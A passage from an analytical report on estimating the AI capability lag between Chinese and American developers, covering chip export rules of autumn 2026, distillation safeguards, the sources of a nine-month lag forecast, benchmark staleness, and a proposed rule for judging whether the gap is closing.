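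The 87 also leave out people who never went to America. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. China's talent could therefore be growing even if few researchers return. Qian makes a stronger argument when she says this growth would be too slow to matter during a slowdown of a year or two.

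The argument from data has a different flaw. China's government treats data as a national asset, but Qian notes that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that outsiders can't access the data in apps such as WeChat. Chinese and American developers therefore pre-train on much the same web data, most of it Western. For later training they need specialised tasks and expert work, which surveillance records don't supply.

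Commercial success and wide use depend on price as well as capability, so a follower can gain users while its lag grows. Those users may still affect the lag later through the money they bring in. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have much less to spend on the next generation of models.

### What tightened in autumn 2026

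Chinese developers lost some access to two inputs at about the same time. American companies made their models harder to distil, and on 19 November the US Commerce Department began restricting the rental of advanced chips abroad. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

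Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). So nobody yet knows how much computing power the rule will remove.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It is still high for a small group, so the rule could severely limit Moonshot while hardly affecting a university lab. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than seven months to complete a training run as large as Kimi K2.5's, but less than three days to complete a $100,000 run.

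Rental prices are an early but noisy sign of the rule's effect. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, quotes Ronit Jain, who runs the start-up Liquid Compute. He said that Asian data centres were trying to sell American customers capacity meant for Chinese ones. His company's index shows that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But Jain said the price had also fallen during October, before the rule, and it was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. This is thin evidence of a glut, because he didn't name any buyers or sellers and his company is building an exchange for computing power.

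Reports about Z.ai's late GLM-5.5 show how easily people confuse the effects of chip restrictions with those of safeguards against distillation. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. But in the Reuters report, one unnamed person blames the missed November date partly on better safeguards against distillation, and expects the chip rule to push the launch into 2027. The dates fit the Reuters version, since the chip rule began only on 19 November and gave existing suppliers 90 days.

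Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation would affect smaller updates first, while limits on rented chips would affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. If he is right, the effects of the safeguards should show up in updates this winter, and those of the chip limits in the flagships of 2027. The effects should also differ by developer. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Reuters' source at Moonshot said that capacity inside China couldn't make up for what the company would lose.

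Followers can partly make up for reduced access to chips. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably stockpiled Nvidia chips, and that middlemen might rent out capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. Moonshot has been looking for chips in Europe. The smaller companies are more vulnerable because they make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money. An investor may therefore see a delay at Moonshot as a threat to the company, even if China's lag hardly changes because Alibaba releases a comparable model.

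### Where the nine months come from

At the end of November, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if the crackdown on distillation slowed their developers. It started from a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, but didn't say who came up with the "estimated nine months" or how.

The nine-month figure in the Tom's Hardware article may come from doubling a shorter estimate. In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* also gave a lag of three to six months, and reported an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the lag "could almost double" without distillation. Doubling the midpoint of that range, four and a half months, gives nine. But the Tom's Hardware article doesn't confirm this connection, and doubling the whole range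 would give six to 12 months.

The nine-month figure also appears elsewhere with other meanings. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead". ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's average of seven months and adds two for American companies' unreleased models. These figures don't confirm one another, since one is a conditional forecast, one is a politician's remark and one includes unreleased models.

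Tom's Hardware backs up its figure by citing the six-to-seven-month gap that Epoch AI reported for GLM-5.3, which Tom's Hardware describes as a gap "in intelligence". Epoch measured only cyber skills, so its result doesn't support the figure.

As a forecast, nine months is plausible but unsupported. It is well below the 13 to 14 months that ChinaTalk expects if China could learn nothing from American developers. On Raschka's index, the best open-weight model in early December had matched Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so the lag would also reach nine months on 1 June 2027 if no open-weight model set a new record before then. Moonshot might release Kimi K4 at about that time. The claim is best treated as a scenario until somebody publishes a method.

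### When a score is too old to use

A running estimate also depends on how quickly its scores go out of date. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested this in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* using LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming problems. For each of 28 models, they used its score on one month's problems to predict its score on a later month's, covering problems published between May 2023 and April 2025.

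The predictions were wrong by 8.2 percentage points on average when the earlier problems were one month old, and by 18.7 points when they were 12 months old. These averages count the 28 models as 20 families so that near-identical versions don't dominate. The error still grew when every month had the same number of problems, so months with few problems didn't cause the growth.

The questions go out of date here, while the models stay the same. New problems may be harder, or less like anything in the training data. How fast this happens depends on the test. On ten other sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and medical papers, predictions from the latest month were off by only about 1.7 points.

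An average over all past years can also keep a former leader in first place. On a test of classifying scientific papers by their titles, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B ranked first by this average in each of 11 years, although a Qwen model from Alibaba did better in ten of those years.

The newest score isn't always the best guide to who is ahead. When Thomas and colleagues chose models by the latest month's score alone, they picked the best one less often than when they used the average of all earlier months. Much of the error is common to all models, because a hard month lowers every model's score. A lag depends on the difference between two models' scores, so this common error cancels out as long as both models answered the same questions.

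This suggests a rule for discarding data:

1. Compare two models only on the same questions, whatever the age of those questions.
2. For today's score gap, pool several recent months of questions. Six months is a reasonable limit.
3. After 12 months, stop using a set of questions to judge how good a model is now. On LiveCodeBench, the error had more than doubled by then.
4. Keep old scores for dating when the frontier passed a level, which requires a scale that stays the same.

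The six-month limit is a judgement, and a slower-changing test could justify a longer one. The rule may leave a small group with no scores, in which case the group would have to run newer questions itself.

### What to record

A useful tracker can fit in a spreadsheet with one row for each model and test:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Developer, country, open or closed, and budget if known | shows whose lag it is |
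| Dates of general access and of published weights | allows comparison of like with like |
| Score, standard error, tester and version of the test | exposes changes of scale |
| Harness, token limit, age of the questions, public or private | explains sudden jumps |
| First closed model to reach the score, and last one clearly beaten | gives the lag and its range |
| Leader's score on that day and its gain over the past year | shows who sped up |
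| Training compute, source of the chips and any teacher models | separates homegrown inputs from borrowed ones |

The analyst should add a row whenever either side sets a record, and calculate the current lag and score gap on the first of every month. Inputs change more slowly, so a quarterly check is enough unless a new rule or a blocked data source makes one urgent. When a tester revises an index, the analyst should recalculate all the old lags and keep the previous edition, so readers can see which changes came from the revision.

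For small groups, most of the last row will be empty. The analyst can instead record the rental price of a common chip, the best model that fits on one, and the results of every team in a chosen grant programme, including the failures.

A published estimate should name the scale and give a range. For Kimi K2.6 it might read: "On the ECI, the model was 5.0 months behind the frontier at release (2.4 to 8.4 months if the standard error is 2 points). The score gap was 6 points, and the frontier was gaining 12 points a year." The low end of the range treats the follower as level unless it is clearly worse, and the high end treats it as level only if it is clearly better. Results from private tests and any correction for holding times should go on separate lines, because averaging them in would hide why the estimates differ.

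### When to say that the gap is closing

There is no accepted rule for this. One possible rule is to write "closing" only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. On private or fresh tests, the average lag of the last three record-setting releases is at least two months shorter than that of the three before.
2. The average score gap on the same scale hasn't widened between the two periods.
3. The leaders released better models during the later period, so the follower wasn't merely catching up with a frontier that stood still in public.

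Three releases are needed on each side because lags at release vary so much. The five in Raschka's table have a standard deviation of about a month and a half. If lags on private tests vary as much, and independently, the first condition has these chances of being met:

| True fall in the average lag | Chance of meeting the first condition |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| 1 month | 21% |
| 2 months | 50% |
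| 3 months | 79% |
| 4 months | 95% |

Someone who makes six independent checks while nothing is changing still has about a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. The other two conditions would prevent some of these false alarms.

The rule would have excluded an alarm in October 2026 that rested on one release and one test with an upper limit. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 81.1 points on the LiveBench benchmark with Anthropic's best score of 83.4. DeepSeek ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

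The rule would still produce other false alarms. If the frontier speeds up, the lag can shrink and the rule will return "closing" even though the score gap hasn't narrowed. Requiring the score gap to narrow as well would prevent this, but it would also reject more real improvements. Printing the frontier's pace beside the verdict is simpler. Leaders could also cause a false alarm by satisfying the third condition with weaker models while keeping their best ones in-house.

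The rule will also miss real changes, mostly because it is slow. In July, AISI's estimate of the cyber lag was about two and a half months shorter than its estimate for 2025, but the new figure rested on two models, too few for the rule to register a change. The next month, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Someone defending a hospital should watch for the first open model that passes a dangerous threshold rather than wait for six releases. The rule is also of little use for tracking small groups, because few of them ever release six record-setting models.

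### The follower's position in December 2026

At the start of December, two measures of Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to disagree. It scored 47 points on the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. On the older index that Raschka keeps fixed, it was 93 days behind.

The 18 points and the 93 days can both be right, because only the points reflect Fable 5.2's advance. The points also depend on tests that Artificial Analysis added recently, including one that measures how often models invent facts. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models do slightly worse on the new tests. The scale has clearly changed, because the older Kimi K3 scored 57 on the July version. To turn 18 points into months, an analyst would have to find the first closed model that scored 47 on the current version.

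The fixed index gives consistent dates, but developers have had longer to practise for its tests. Earlier in 2026, open-weight models were about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. Adding those four months to Raschka's three months gives about seven, which matches Epoch AI's average lag for China since 2023. A fair entry for December is therefore three months on a familiar public scale and perhaps seven on unfamiliar work, though the second figure is much less certain.

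Under the rule, the verdict has to be "undecided" rather than "closing", because nobody has published results for six releases on one private scale. Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, but that is a single pair of releases on a public index. CAISI's estimates fell further, from eight months in May to six in July and four in August. However, CAISI changed its tests between the first two estimates, and the third covers only cyber skills.

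The evidence doesn't establish that the lag is widening either, since the leaders had only just released their November flagships. The inputs suggest the lag will grow in 2027, but we can't tell from them by how much while the licence decisions are pending.

GLM-5.5 will be an early test. Suppose Z.ai releases it on 28 February 2027. If it equals Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index, it will be 3.6 months behind, and the restrictions will have done little visible harm by then. If it only equals Fable 5.1, it will be 5.9 months behind.
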